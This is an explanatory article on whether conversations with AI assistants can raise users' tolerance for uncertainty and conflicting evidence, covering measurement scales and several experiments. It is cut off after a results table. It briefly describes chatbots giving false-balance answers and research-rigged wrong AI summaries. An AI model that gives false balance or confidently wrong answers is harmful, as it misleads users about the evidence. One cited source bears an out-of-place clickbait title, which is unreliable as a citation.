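# Can AI Assistants Raise Users' Tolerance for Uncertainty and Conflicting Evidence?

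## What tolerance for uncertainty means, and what would count as a gain

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that answers questions in conversation. People ask these assistants about health, money, politics and science, and on many of these questions the evidence is thin, still coming in, or conflicting, meaning that different findings or sources support different answers. Tolerance for uncertainty is the ability to leave such a question open for as long as the evidence does, without distress or a forced answer. Psychologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century and long treated it as a fixed personality trait. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty Tolerance Conceptual Modelling* recounts how more recent research has weakened that view. If the trait can change, regular conversation with an assistant might change it, for better or worse.

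### Three questions about alcohol

Suppose a 60-year-old woman drinks a glass or two of wine most evenings. She asks an assistant whether heavy drinking is bad for people, whether a glass of wine a day protects the heart, and whether a drinker her age would do better to stop or cut down.

Researchers have settled that heavy drinking is harmful. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) describes strong evidence that it raises the risk of the leading causes of death, including heart disease, cancer and stroke. Laine Perfas (2026), in *A clearer picture of drinking and disease*, reports on a newer review by Sinclair Carr, Jürgen Rehm and colleagues, who count more than 60 diseases caused entirely by alcohol. A tolerant reasoner says without hedging that heavy drinking is harmful. Someone who replies that scientists are always changing their minds may sound modest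 but has misjudged the evidence.

Competent groups have reached different conclusions about drinking a glass a day. *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* (Lowry, 2024) reports that the National Academies committee concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have lower rates of death overall and from cardiovascular disease than people who never drink, but that moderate drinking is associated with more breast cancer. A later study by Kevin Shield, Katherine Keyes and colleagues found no protective effect on overall health at any level of drinking, and a 1 in 25 risk of dying from alcohol at 14 drinks a week, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Research Links Even Low Alcohol Consumption to Cancer, Heart Disease*. Shield and Keyes allow that light drinking may be associated with less heart disease and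 stroke, but they find that the other harms outweigh this.

Part of the conflict disappears once the woman sees that "good for the heart" and "good for me" are separate claims. The rest comes from differences in method. Conventional studies compare people who drink different amounts and often find less heart disease among light drinkers. Mendelian randomisation studies, which use genetic information, often find no such link. Carr's explanation is that light drinkers may also be richer or eat better, so that the benefits of their diet are attributed to wine. Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues (2026), in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*, object that the genetic studies rest on doubtful assumptions of their own. A tolerant reasoner can still lean one way. She might say that a benefit to the heart is possible, that an overall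 benefit looks doubtful, and that a good trial would change her view.

Nobody knows yet whether drinkers of her age do better to stop or to cut down, and the right answer today is to say so, perhaps with a date for looking again. Martínez-González and colleagues are running a trial, UNATI, that should help. They plan to assign more than 10,000 Spanish drinkers aged 50 to 75 to four years of coaching towards either abstinence or moderation. Their grant runs to November 2028, but they acknowledge that effects on cancer may take up to ten years to show.

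Tolerating uncertainty does not excuse the woman with the wine from deciding what to do at dinner. *Uncertainty tolerance in healthcare* (Han and Hofmann, 2025) makes acting while unsure central to its account of tolerance. It gives the example of a patient with advanced cancer who must at some point stop going over the possibilities and accept or refuse a treatment with unknown benefits and harms. Similarly, the woman with the wine can cut down this month for her own reasons and still think the medical question is open.

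Psychologists have a more exact standard, which they call actively open-minded thinking. In *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues*, Baron and High (2019) say that people should stop thinking when it is no longer worth the time and effort, consider the possible conclusions fairly, and base their confidence on the balance and amount of evidence so far. Endless deliberation and snap judgments both fail this standard. So does doubting that heavy drinking is harmful, because there is a great deal of evidence and nearly all of it points one way.

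Giving both sides equal weight is the mistake that most resembles tolerance, and an assistant could encourage it by answering every question with one paragraph for and one against. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed participants a table of how many experts on a panel took each view. The experts were film critics or economists, depending on the study. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read one comment from each side and knew how Koehler had picked the comments. Those who read the comments distinguished less sharply between panels that largely agreed and panels that were split, even though they had the exact counts. They were also less likely to think that the experts on the high-consensus issues agreed enough to guide government policy. None of these participants talked to an assistant,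 but a chatbot's for-and-against answer has much the same form. When participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) disliked an AI response, their reasons included false balance and overconfidence about contested claims.

Clinicians speak of intolerance of uncertainty when a person finds the unknown distressing and acts to remove the doubt. Most research definitions accordingly describe tolerance as endurance, which means feeling less fear and hesitating less, whatever the evidence. Han and Hofmann object that fear is sometimes useful, since it may keep a patient away from a risky procedure, and that uncertainty is sometimes welcome, since an untested drug leaves room for hope. They would define tolerance as a capacity to adapt, of which nobody can have too much. They also discuss other writers on medicine who think a doctor can be too tolerant. This dispute matters less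 than it seems for the factual questions people put to an assistant, because the evidence limits how much doubt is reasonable. For example, a person who calmly treats the harm of heavy drinking as an open question is still wrong, because the evidence has settled it.

### Belief, confidence and disposition

Suppose the woman starts out 80% sure that a daily glass protects the heart. A conversation might bring her down to 20%, which reverses her belief but leaves her just as confident in the opposite view. It might instead bring her to 60%, so that she keeps the belief but is less confident in it. Or she might stay at 80% but change her disposition, meaning the way she handles open questions in general. For example, a month later she reads that some vitamin prevents colds and, before making up her mind, looks for the studies that found no effect.

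For a yes-or-no claim, belief and confidence fit on one scale. A person's belief is the side of 50% they are on, and their confidence is how far they are from 50%. But the scale doesn't separate the balance of the evidence from its amount. The woman could be at 50% on the claim about a glass a day because she has read many studies with conflicting results, and at 50% on the claim about stopping or cutting down because no large trial has reported. One new trial should move her estimate much further on the second claim than on the first.

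Disposition is harder to observe than ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* distinguishes a good thinker's abilities, which an observer can identify directly, from their dispositions, which have to be inferred. A person who can list the evidence on both sides when an experimenter asks may never do so at home.

Most experiments with AI assistants measure belief or confidence on the topic of the conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026), for instance, concerns dialogues that weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Someone who gives up a false theory after such a dialogue is better informed, but she may be just as quick to accept the next one. Tolerance for uncertainty is a more general disposition, and few researchers have tested whether assistants raise it.

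One reason is that many researchers expected to find no effect. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, describe this pessimism in research on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and can be revised. The general trait looked so stable that experimenters mostly tried to raise humility about a single topic, and even a five-week philosophy course had no systematic effect on the trait. Mahjabin and Baten tried to change the general trait by giving 400 people either a structured dialogue about humility or an unrelated conversation of the same length. The dialogue raised scores on a general humility questionnaire by 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later. This is much closer to a test of disposition than a change of mind about one theory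 is, although humility is related to tolerance for uncertainty rather than identical to it, and the questionnaire measures how people describe themselves.

### Gains, dependence and how an experiment tells them apart

A gain means that a person handles open questions better at a later time, without the assistant, and on topics the conversation did not cover. "Better" has to mean closer to the evidence, so the woman should be readier to say that nobody knows yet about stopping or cutting down, but no more hesitant about heavy drinking. The other conditions are needed because easier tests mislead. If the new questions are also about alcohol, she may simply remember what the assistant told her, and if she still has the assistant open, her score partly reflects its help.

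Dependence means doing well only while the assistant is available, with no gain, or a loss, once it is gone. The clearest case so far is an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), in which 354 people were given 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. The other group worked alone throughout. On the last three problems, the group that had lost GPT-5 solved 57% on average, and the group that had worked alone solved 74%.

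In this randomised experiment, chance decided who got the assistant. Assignment didn't depend on skill or motivation, so the two groups should start out alike on average, and a later difference should come from the assistant or from luck. The people who worked alone were the control group, and their results show what would have happened without the assistant.

Researchers compare results across different tests by converting them into effect sizes. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the fractions experiment, the gap was 17 percentage points and the spread about 38, which gives a d of roughly −0.45, negative because the assistant's users did worse. The effect size also depends on which spread is used. Mahjabin and Baten report g = 0.46 for their 0.19-point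 improvement, which is consistent with dividing by the spread of people's changes, about 0.4 points. Dividing by the spread of the starting scores, 0.76 points, gives about 0.25.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They did this after randomisation, and weak participants with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers, so the first result was probably too large. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they screened participants on a short test before GPT-5 was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% (d = −0.20). People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems in the first experiment, 20% against 11%, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a loss of persistence. In the second experiment the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

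People who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The two groups had done similarly on the opening test, but they chose how to use GPT-5, so the comparison cannot establish that asking for answers caused the lower score.

A researcher who measures many outcomes will usually find one that improved by luck, and can then present it as if it had been the main outcome from the start. To prevent this, researchers preregister their studies, publishing their main outcome and analysis plan before the data come in. Martínez-González and colleagues registered the alcohol trial in March 2024 and began recruiting in May.

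There is also a milder form of dependence, in which users gain nothing from AI help and may not notice. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game scored in discs. In later rounds without help, their advantage over the control group fell to a quarter of a disc per game (d = 0.08), which could easily be due to chance, but they still rated their own success higher than the control group did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar problem with logic puzzles, where predictions based on people's scores with the AI overestimated how well they did after it was removed. Feeling improved and scoring well with the assistant open are therefore both poor evidence of a gain. However, fractions, puzzles and games have correct answers, and weighing studies that disagree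 is a different skill, so the effects may differ in size there.

For open questions, either result is plausible. An assistant can lay out the conventional and the genetic studies side by side, explain why they disagree, and keep answering follow-up questions, which few doctors have time to do. But it can also answer the same question in one confident sentence, which ends the user's doubt before they have had any practice in living with it. Liu and colleagues suspect that instant answers lead people to expect them. Many users may also prefer such answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may favour an answer over a refusal even when the answer is less reliable. Participants with a strong need for closure, who tolerate uncertainty least, distinguished less sharply between genuine answers and invented ones.

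## How tolerance for uncertainty is measured

Researchers can measure tolerance for uncertainty by asking people to describe themselves on a questionnaire, or by giving them a task and recording what they do. Most studies use questionnaires, although the scores have often predicted people's behavior in the tasks poorly.

Two numbers summarise a questionnaire's reliability. Cronbach's alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more strongly people's answers to the different items correlate. Psychologists usually want it to be at least 0.7. The retest correlation is close to 1 if people who fill in the questionnaire twice keep the same rank order. A questionnaire can do well on both and still measure the wrong thing, so it also matters whether its scores predict behaviour.

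### The questionnaires

For a long time the most common questionnaire was Budner's 1962 tolerance-of-ambiguity scale, on which people rate 16 statements from 1 to 7. UBC Sauder's *Intolerance of Ambiguity Scale* gives as examples the statements that an expert without a definite answer probably doesn't know much and that a complicated problem is more fun than a simple one. The second is about enjoying puzzles, but someone who agrees with the first would presumably think less of an assistant that admitted nobody knows the answer.

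This mixture may explain why the scale has high retest reliability but low internal consistency. Lietz (2023), in *Measuring Tolerance for Ambiguity*, reports a retest correlation of 0.85 over intervals of two weeks to two months, but an alpha of only 0.49. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* reports an alpha of 0.57, which is still low. People's total scores are stable, but each total probably combines several different tastes.

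Later versions are more internally consistent. McLain's 13 items have an alpha of 0.83, and the 12 items that Herman and colleagues published in 2010 have an alpha of 0.73. Herman's group designed their scale for research on contact between cultures, and its items cover valuing diverse people and coping with unfamiliar things, so an experienced traveller could score well on it and still insist on a firm answer about wine.

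There is little evidence that scores for tolerance of ambiguity predict relevant behaviour. Lietz lists links with creativity, helpfulness towards others and students' choice of less structured careers, none of which involves weighing evidence. There may also be no single general trait to measure, since *Tolerance of ambiguity as a content specific construct* reports that people's tolerance varies with the subject. If so, a conversation about alcohol could make someone more tolerant of unresolved medical questions but barely change their score on a general questionnaire.

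Anxiety researchers use the 12-item Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale, which *Fearing the unknown* (2007) introduced. Seven items concern dread of what may happen and five concern being unable to act. *Is it time to stock up?*, a study of panic buying, quotes one of each: "I can't stand being taken by surprise" and "I must get away from all uncertain situations". The scale's internal consistency (alpha) is 0.91, according to *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and its scores correlate at 0.96 with those on the 27-item original. *Child Abuse and Neglect and Obsessive–Compulsive Personality Traits* gives a five-week retest correlation of 0.74 for the longer version.

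The scale is therefore reliable, but its items concern feelings, not whether the uncertainty is warranted. Someone who calmly doubts a settled finding could score the same as someone who is calm about an open question.

Need for closure is the desire for any answer rather than confusion. Roets and Van Hiel, in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, describe two tendencies behind it, to "seize" on an answer quickly and then to "freeze" on it. The original questionnaire, from *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994), covers liking for order and predictability, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. Roets and Van Hiel cut a revised version from 41 items to 15, using data from 1,584 people. *Cognitive styles and psi* gives the short version's alpha as 0.87 and quotes the item "I dislike questions which could be answered in many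 different ways". The retest correlation was 0.79 among 93 people who took the short version twice, a month apart.

The 41-item version was created because the original decisiveness items measured how easily people could make up their minds, not how much they wanted to. In an earlier paper, Roets and Van Hiel wrote replacements that predicted seizing over and above ability, which the old items did not. So need for closure has at least some connection with behaviour. It also predicts a preference for similar people and less diverse social networks, according to *Need for cognitive closure predicts preference for similar others*. Neither result shows that high scorers settle a question before the evidence justifies it, though the seizing result comes close.

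In questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking, people rate standards of good thinking, such as whether one ought to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. There are several versions of different lengths, so no single reliability figure applies to them all. Baron and High found that people who endorse these standards are sensitive to cues about whether a source is trustworthy, and judging sources is part of weighing conflicting evidence. However, people can endorse a standard without following it.

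The general intellectual humility scale has six items, which people rate from 1 to 7. One is "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and another is about being willing to change one's opinions when faced with conflicting evidence. Mahjabin and Baten found alphas between 0.86 and 0.90. In their control group, scores before and after an unrelated chat correlated at 0.90.

Researchers disagree about whether people who score high on humility scales behave humbly. Mahjabin and Baten cite research linking humility scores to seeking information and evaluating arguments. But *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale* (Westbrook, 2022) found that, in a sample of 481 people, scores had little or no relation to holding epistemically unwarranted beliefs, and none to holding them as certainly true. High scorers also had a larger bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself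 less biased than other people. They were more likely to accept that humans are warming the climate, after allowing for political orientation, but they were no less politically divided on the question.

Westbrook argues that these results fit a suspected problem with self-report. People who lack humility may not know they lack it, and so rate themselves highly. Most questionnaires depend on some self-knowledge, but a humility questionnaire is meant partly to detect a lack of self-knowledge.

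### Why scores can rise after a lesson

Mahjabin and Baten instructed their experiment's chatbot to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. The six questionnaire items cover the same three things. Participants explained humility in their own words, applied it to scenarios, made up examples in which it helps, and then filled in the questionnaire again.

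Someone who has just spent 12 minutes on the lesson knows which answers are the admirable ones. When participants work out what a study is about and respond accordingly, psychologists call it a demand effect. This can happen without lying. A participant asked whether she reconsiders her opinions may recall the example she gave the chatbot five minutes earlier, or she may now have a broader idea of what counts as reconsidering. The lesson could also lower scores by making her notice how rarely she changes her mind.

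The control group does not remove this problem. Its members talked to the same model about health care, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. Comparing the groups removes the effects of chatting to an AI and of answering the same questions twice, but only the treatment group had just learned what a humble answer looks like. The difference was still there two weeks later, which is some evidence that participants were not merely being polite, although they could have remembered the lesson for that long.

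Mahjabin and Baten point to evidence that such questionnaires are not unduly distorted by respondents' wish to look good. That is reassuring for ordinary respondents, but less so for people who have just had a lesson in humility. They explain that they did not use a behavioural test because the same behaviour can have different motives. A person who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may dislike conflict, and one who looks up more information may be humble, curious or anxious. They conclude that the field needs a set of tasks that can separate humility from these other motives.

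### When one person's change exceeds measurement error

Scores also wobble for no interesting reason. The reliable change index compares a person's change with the amount that measurement error alone would typically produce:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) / (√2 × SD × √(1 − reliability))

SD is the standard deviation, or spread, of people's scores at the start. Multiplying it by √(1 − reliability) gives the typical error in one score, and the √2 accounts for error in both the before and after scores. By convention, a change is reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance to about 5% of people who had not changed.

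For the humility scale, Mahjabin and Baten used a standard deviation of 0.763 and took alpha, 0.864, as the reliability. The typical error in one score is therefore 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864), or about 0.28 points. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.40 for the difference between two scores, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.78. A person's score therefore has to rise by about 0.78 points on the seven-point scale before the improvement exceeds measurement error.

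The average benefit in their trial was 0.19 points, a quarter of that threshold. Errors in individual scores largely cancel out in an average across 200 people, so researchers can be confident that a group improved even when they cannot tell which of its members did.

The threshold depends on which reliability estimate goes into the formula. Alpha accounts for disagreement between items on one occasion, but not for ordinary changes from week to week. If humility scores were only as stable over a month as scores on the short need-for-closure scale (a retest correlation of 0.79), the threshold would be about 0.97 points. The index also can't separate demand effects from real change, so a participant who raises every answer because the lesson seemed to call for it will pass the threshold as easily as one who has become humbler.

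### Scoring what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is whether people suspend judgment, meaning that they say "I don't know" when they could have guessed. More of this is not always better, so a researcher needs a rule for when it is right. Suppose a correct answer earns g, a wrong one costs l, and declining earns nothing. A participant whose chance of being right is p can expect to earn, by answering,

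p × g − (1 − p) × l

She should answer only if this is more than zero, which rearranges to

p > l / (g + l)

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, a participant should answer only when her chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making, so a study without penalties cannot show that anyone guessed too often.

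In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films. One group worked without AI, gaining 10 cents for each correct answer and losing 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants reported an average confidence of about 38 out of 100 and were correct 33% of the time, yet they declined only 21% of the questions. If the 33% is a share of all the questions, they got 46% wrong and lost about 1.3 cents per question, so they would have done better by declining everything. Some no doubt knew some of the answers, but as a group they answered too often.

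How often people decline to answer also depends on how researchers run the experiment. In their next experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues stopped asking for confidence and reminded participants of the stakes before every question. The share of questions declined without AI rose to 41%. The reminders cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose among people with no money at stake, from 17% to 32%. Marcoccia and colleagues had suspected that asking people how confident they are encourages them to guess. If so, measuring confidence and abstention together may make people abstain less than they otherwise would.

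On a yes-or-no claim, a participant can always choose the side she thinks more likely, which she must consider at least 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, she therefore never expects to gain by saying "I don't know". To make that response worthwhile, the researcher has to make the loss for a wrong answer larger than the gain for a right one.

A more informative task is to give people evidence and measure how far their beliefs move. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* (White and Horvitz) describes as the norm for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose the drinker from the earlier example thinks it 50% likely that a daily glass protects the heart, which is odds of 1 to 1. She reads a study whose result was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her odds should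 rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. Then she reads another whose result was twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so her odds should fall to 3 to 2, or 60%.

A reader who ignores the second study stays at 75%. The order of the studies makes no difference, but the multiplication is valid only if they are independent. If the apparent benefits of wine in both studies came from a better diet, the second would add less than its odds imply.

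The Brier rule scores a stated probability once the truth is known. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. If 60% is the right belief, the expected scores are:

| Stated belief | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (counts both studies) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 75% (ignores the second) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | about 0.26 |
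| 50% (ignores both) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a person who reads only the favourable study does worse than one who reads nothing. The expected penalty for stating the wrong probability is the square of its distance from the right one, here 0.15² or about 0.02. Participants therefore get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

That penalty is small compared with how much chance affects the score on any single question. The average gap between the 60% reader's score and the 75% reader's would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 170 questions like this one. A researcher who has constructed the evidence herself can skip the outcomes and compare each answer directly with the 60% that the evidence supports.

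The gap matters more when people must decide whether to answer. Suppose a mistake loses twice as many points as a correct answer gains, so that people should answer only if they are more than 67% confident. The reader who is 60% confident should say "I don't know", but the one who ignored the contrary study thinks she should answer.

Real questions seldom have agreed odds, so White and Horvitz chose medical treatments that had already been assessed by Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many trials. They recorded people's beliefs and confidence before, during and after a web search, and found that searchers favoured results that fitted their existing beliefs. However, their method needs a trusted answer, and tolerance matters most on questions that don't have one yet. For those questions, a researcher can check whether a person's confidence fits the evidence so far, but somebody has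 to judge how strong that evidence is.

### Whether the questionnaires and the tasks agree

Each kind of measure misses things that the other might detect. The drinker could correctly arrive at 60%, decline to answer, and then lie awake worrying. The task would show good performance, and only a questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty would detect the distress. Updating tasks also give people both studies, so the tasks test ability rather than disposition. A participant may also say "I don't know" out of boredom.

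If the two kinds of measure captured the same trait, people who report hating uncertainty should act differently when they face it. In 2011, Luhmann and colleagues gave 50 people repeated choices between a 50% chance of 4 cents now and a 70% chance of 6 cents after a wait of 5 to 20 seconds. Those who scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty were less willing to wait for the better option, even though choosing early did not bring the next trial any sooner. *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards* (Cobos, Quintero and colleagues, 2024), the most careful test, repeated the experiment with 313 students and found almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.01.

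With that many people, a correlation much stronger than 0.12, positive or negative, is unlikely. Students who discounted delayed money more steeply on a separate questionnaire waited less often (a correlation of −0.25), so the task can detect at least some differences between people. Cobos and colleagues still think the idea should be tested again with a better task.

In *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty*, Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka (2025) used medical choices instead, asking 100 people in Germany to choose between imaginary painkillers 120 times. In half the choices, participants could read the chances of relief and side effects. In the other half, they had to discover them by clicking to simulate taking the drug, as often as they liked. Intolerance scores had almost no correlation with the number of clicks (0.02), although someone who cannot bear missing information might be expected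 to click more. The scores also didn't predict how heavily people weighed side effects or how much they exaggerated small risks. Across the main measures, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.08.

This study is weaker evidence because a sample of 100 could miss a true correlation of 0.2, few participants had high intolerance scores, and none were in pain. But other results don't support the questionnaire any better. Paul and colleagues describe mixed findings from the beads task, in which people draw beads from a container until they feel ready to judge which colour predominates. In *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, people with higher intolerance scores chose a lottery with unknown odds more often (a correlation of 0.29), the opposite of what one would expect. That result may be due to chance, since the study had only 50 participants and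 the link disappeared when the researchers estimated attitudes to ambiguity with a computational model.

The questionnaires also correlate only moderately with each other. Lietz cites a correlation of 0.48 between need for closure and intolerance of ambiguity, so each score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. A conversation might lower one score without changing the other.

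Most of these tasks involve waiting, gambling or side effects. How a person feels about surprises may not predict whether they weigh two conflicting studies fairly or read only the one they like. A direct test would give the same people the questionnaires and a set of conflicting studies, then check whether the high scorers end up closer to 60%.

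## Conversations that teach users to question their own beliefs

An assistant can directly teach people to question their beliefs by explaining intellectual humility and asking them to apply it to their own opinions. It can also work less directly, by suggesting humbler wording for something the user wrote, coaching them in checking sources, or asking a question where it would normally explain. Experimenters have tried each of these methods, and the results depend a good deal on whether they measured self-reports or behavior.

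### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

The trial by Mahjabin and Baten is the most direct test so far of whether talking to an assistant can change how people handle doubt in general. They recruited 400 adults in the United States and had half of them chat by text with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in three stages of four minutes each. The stages follow Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from recalling an idea to creating something with it.

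The stages moved from explaining humility to applying it and then to inventing examples. Along the way, participants analysed their own answers, for instance by separating facts from opinions, and justified their examples.

GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep each reply to about 20 to 40 words and to ask exactly one Socratic question, an open question that gets people to examine their own reasoning. Each question had to build on what the participant had just said. If someone said she would listen to a friend who disagreed with her about wine, the model might ask what the friend would have to show her to change her mind. The model also had to be friendly and accepting, on the theory that people are humbler when they feel understood.

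The other 200 participants had the unrelated conversation, in which the model asked open questions or, if the subject was cats and dogs, argued with them. Everyone filled in the six-item humility questionnaire before the conversation, straight after it and 14 days later, when 346 of the 400 completed it again. These averages follow from the statistical model that Mahjabin and Baten fitted to the scores:

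| Average score (1 to 7) | Before | Straight after | 14 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility dialogue | 5.88 | 6.14 | 6.02 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.90 | 5.98 | 5.86 |

Scores rose by 0.26 points after the humility dialogue and by 0.07 after the unrelated conversation, a difference of 0.19. Immediately after the conversation, 29 people in the humility group (14.5%) had improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 9 (4.5%) in the control group. The large majority of the humility group did not reliably improve.

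Two weeks later the difference between the groups was again 0.19 points, which Mahjabin and Baten describe as persistence without detectable decay. But both groups' scores had fallen by about 0.12 points since the second test, leaving the humility group only 0.14 above where it started. The comparison with the control group is still the right one, because whatever lowered the control group's scores probably lowered the humility group's too. However, the estimate is so imprecise that the effect could have shrunk by up to half without the study detecting it.

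### What the humility trial measured

Mahjabin and Baten used no behavioural test, so they did not check whether participants read conflicting studies more fairly, adjusted their beliefs by the right amount or said "I don't know" more often when they didn't know. The paper also does not mention preregistration.

The average gain equalled about one step on one of the six items, while a participant had to go up by five steps in total to count as reliably improved. But many people had little room to do so. The average score at the start was 5.9, and anyone who began above about 6.2 could not have reached the threshold even with the top answer to every item. A harder questionnaire might have shown a larger effect, or it might have shown that people who call themselves humble have more room to improve than they think.

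Higher scores don't necessarily mean better judgment either. GPT-4.1 was supposed to encourage people to revise their beliefs on strong evidence, but one of the questionnaire items doesn't mention evidence: "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong." Someone who drinks wine in the evening could raise her score on this item by doubting that heavy drinking is harmful.

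Some of the rise may be a demand effect, because the dialogue taught the same ideas that the questionnaire covers. Mahjabin and Baten reply that if the lesson had simply pushed everyone's ratings up, people would have kept their rank order and gained similar amounts. Instead, the correlation between the first two tests was lower in the humility group (0.80) than in the control group (0.90), and individual gains varied more after the humility dialogue. They take this as a sign that some people really changed and others hardly did. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since some people are also keener than others to give the answer they think is expected.

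They also found no sign that the effect depended on party or personality, although with about 100 Republicans in the trial, they could have missed a sizeable difference between parties. People who talked for longer did not gain more.

The researchers conclude that the trial shows a change in humility as measured by questionnaires, but does not directly establish any effect on how people look for information, revise their confidence or evaluate arguments. They list the American sample and the two-week follow-up as limits. They also can't say whether the staged lesson or the Socratic questions caused the change, because the control conversation had neither. A third group that only read about humility for 12 minutes would have helped show whether the conversation added anything to the lesson.

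The most useful addition would be a later task on a new subject. The John Templeton Foundation describes a similar project, which tests whether conversations with AI about commonly misunderstood topics make people more open-minded afterwards.

### Nudging people towards humbler comments

D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*. People wrote humbler comments but did not rate themselves as any humbler.

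In this preregistered experiment, participants joined a mock discussion site and replied to posts that opposed their views on abortion, climate change or immigration, and AI characters answered them. For about half of the 355 people in the analysis, GPT-4.1 first classified each draft comment as humble, neutral or arrogant. Humble drafts went straight onto the site. If a draft was neutral or arrogant, the participant saw a one-sentence suggestion and a rewritten version, and could post the original, the rewrite or something in between. The other participants posted without feedback.

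D'Alonzo and colleagues scored each posted comment as −1 for arrogant, 0 for neutral and 1 for humble, then averaged each person's scores. The nudge raised the average by 0.25, equivalent to one neutral comment in four becoming humble. The nudge did not change how people rated their own humility on eight questions (a difference of 0.00 on a ten-point scale, standard error 0.07).

The rise in humility in the comments is hard to interpret because participants could post what the AI had written for them. To the extent that they did, the score measures the humility of GPT-4.1's writing rather than their own. The same classifier decided who got a suggestion and scored the resulting comments, and the prompt for writing suggestions used nearly the same definition of humility as the classifier. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that the classifier's mistakes make their estimate conservative, since it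 mislabelled about 40% of humble comments, and a similar share of arrogant ones, as neutral. That would follow if it made these mistakes equally often in both groups, but GPT-4.1 may recognise humility more easily in its own rewrites than in sentences people wrote unaided.

The definition is also broad. A comment can count as humble if it states an opinion in the first person without contempt, so adding "I think" may be enough. Because the nudge applied to neutral comments as well as arrogant ones, it could also discourage plain statements of fact. Someone who wrote "heavy drinking causes cancer" might get advice to sound less sure, which would make the comment less accurate.

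D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that people may need time to notice a change in themselves, or may not think that how they treat bots reveals much about them. They add that discussions may improve without people seeing themselves differently. That is fair if the goal is a more civil website, but showing a lasting gain in users would require testing what they write once the suggestions stop, which the study did not do. The researchers kept the original drafts as well as the posted comments, so a partial check is possible. If people were learning, their later drafts should have needed less correction.

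The researchers also randomly assigned people to AI characters that behaved humbly, neutrally or arrogantly. Compared with the neutral characters, humble ones raised the average comment score by 0.10 and arrogant ones lowered it by 0.12. The effects are small, but they don't depend on rewriting, and they suggest that users can pick up an assistant's manner without being taught.

The experiment also offers some support for humility questionnaires. People who rated themselves as humbler at the start later wrote humbler comments, whether or not they got the nudge.

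### Coaching people to check sources

Checking sources is closer to the skill that open questions require, and it is easier to score. In a preregistered trial, *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) asked 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, melatonin helps with jet lag, or traction helps lower back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, only melatonin works.

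One group used an ordinary search page. A second saw the search results below an AI summary that the researchers had rigged to give the wrong answer. A third saw the same wrong summary and also had a chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that coached them in judging information but would not answer the medical question. It taught lateral reading, the practice of leaving a page to see what other sources say about the claim or the publisher.

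| | Search only | Wrong AI summary | Wrong summary and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

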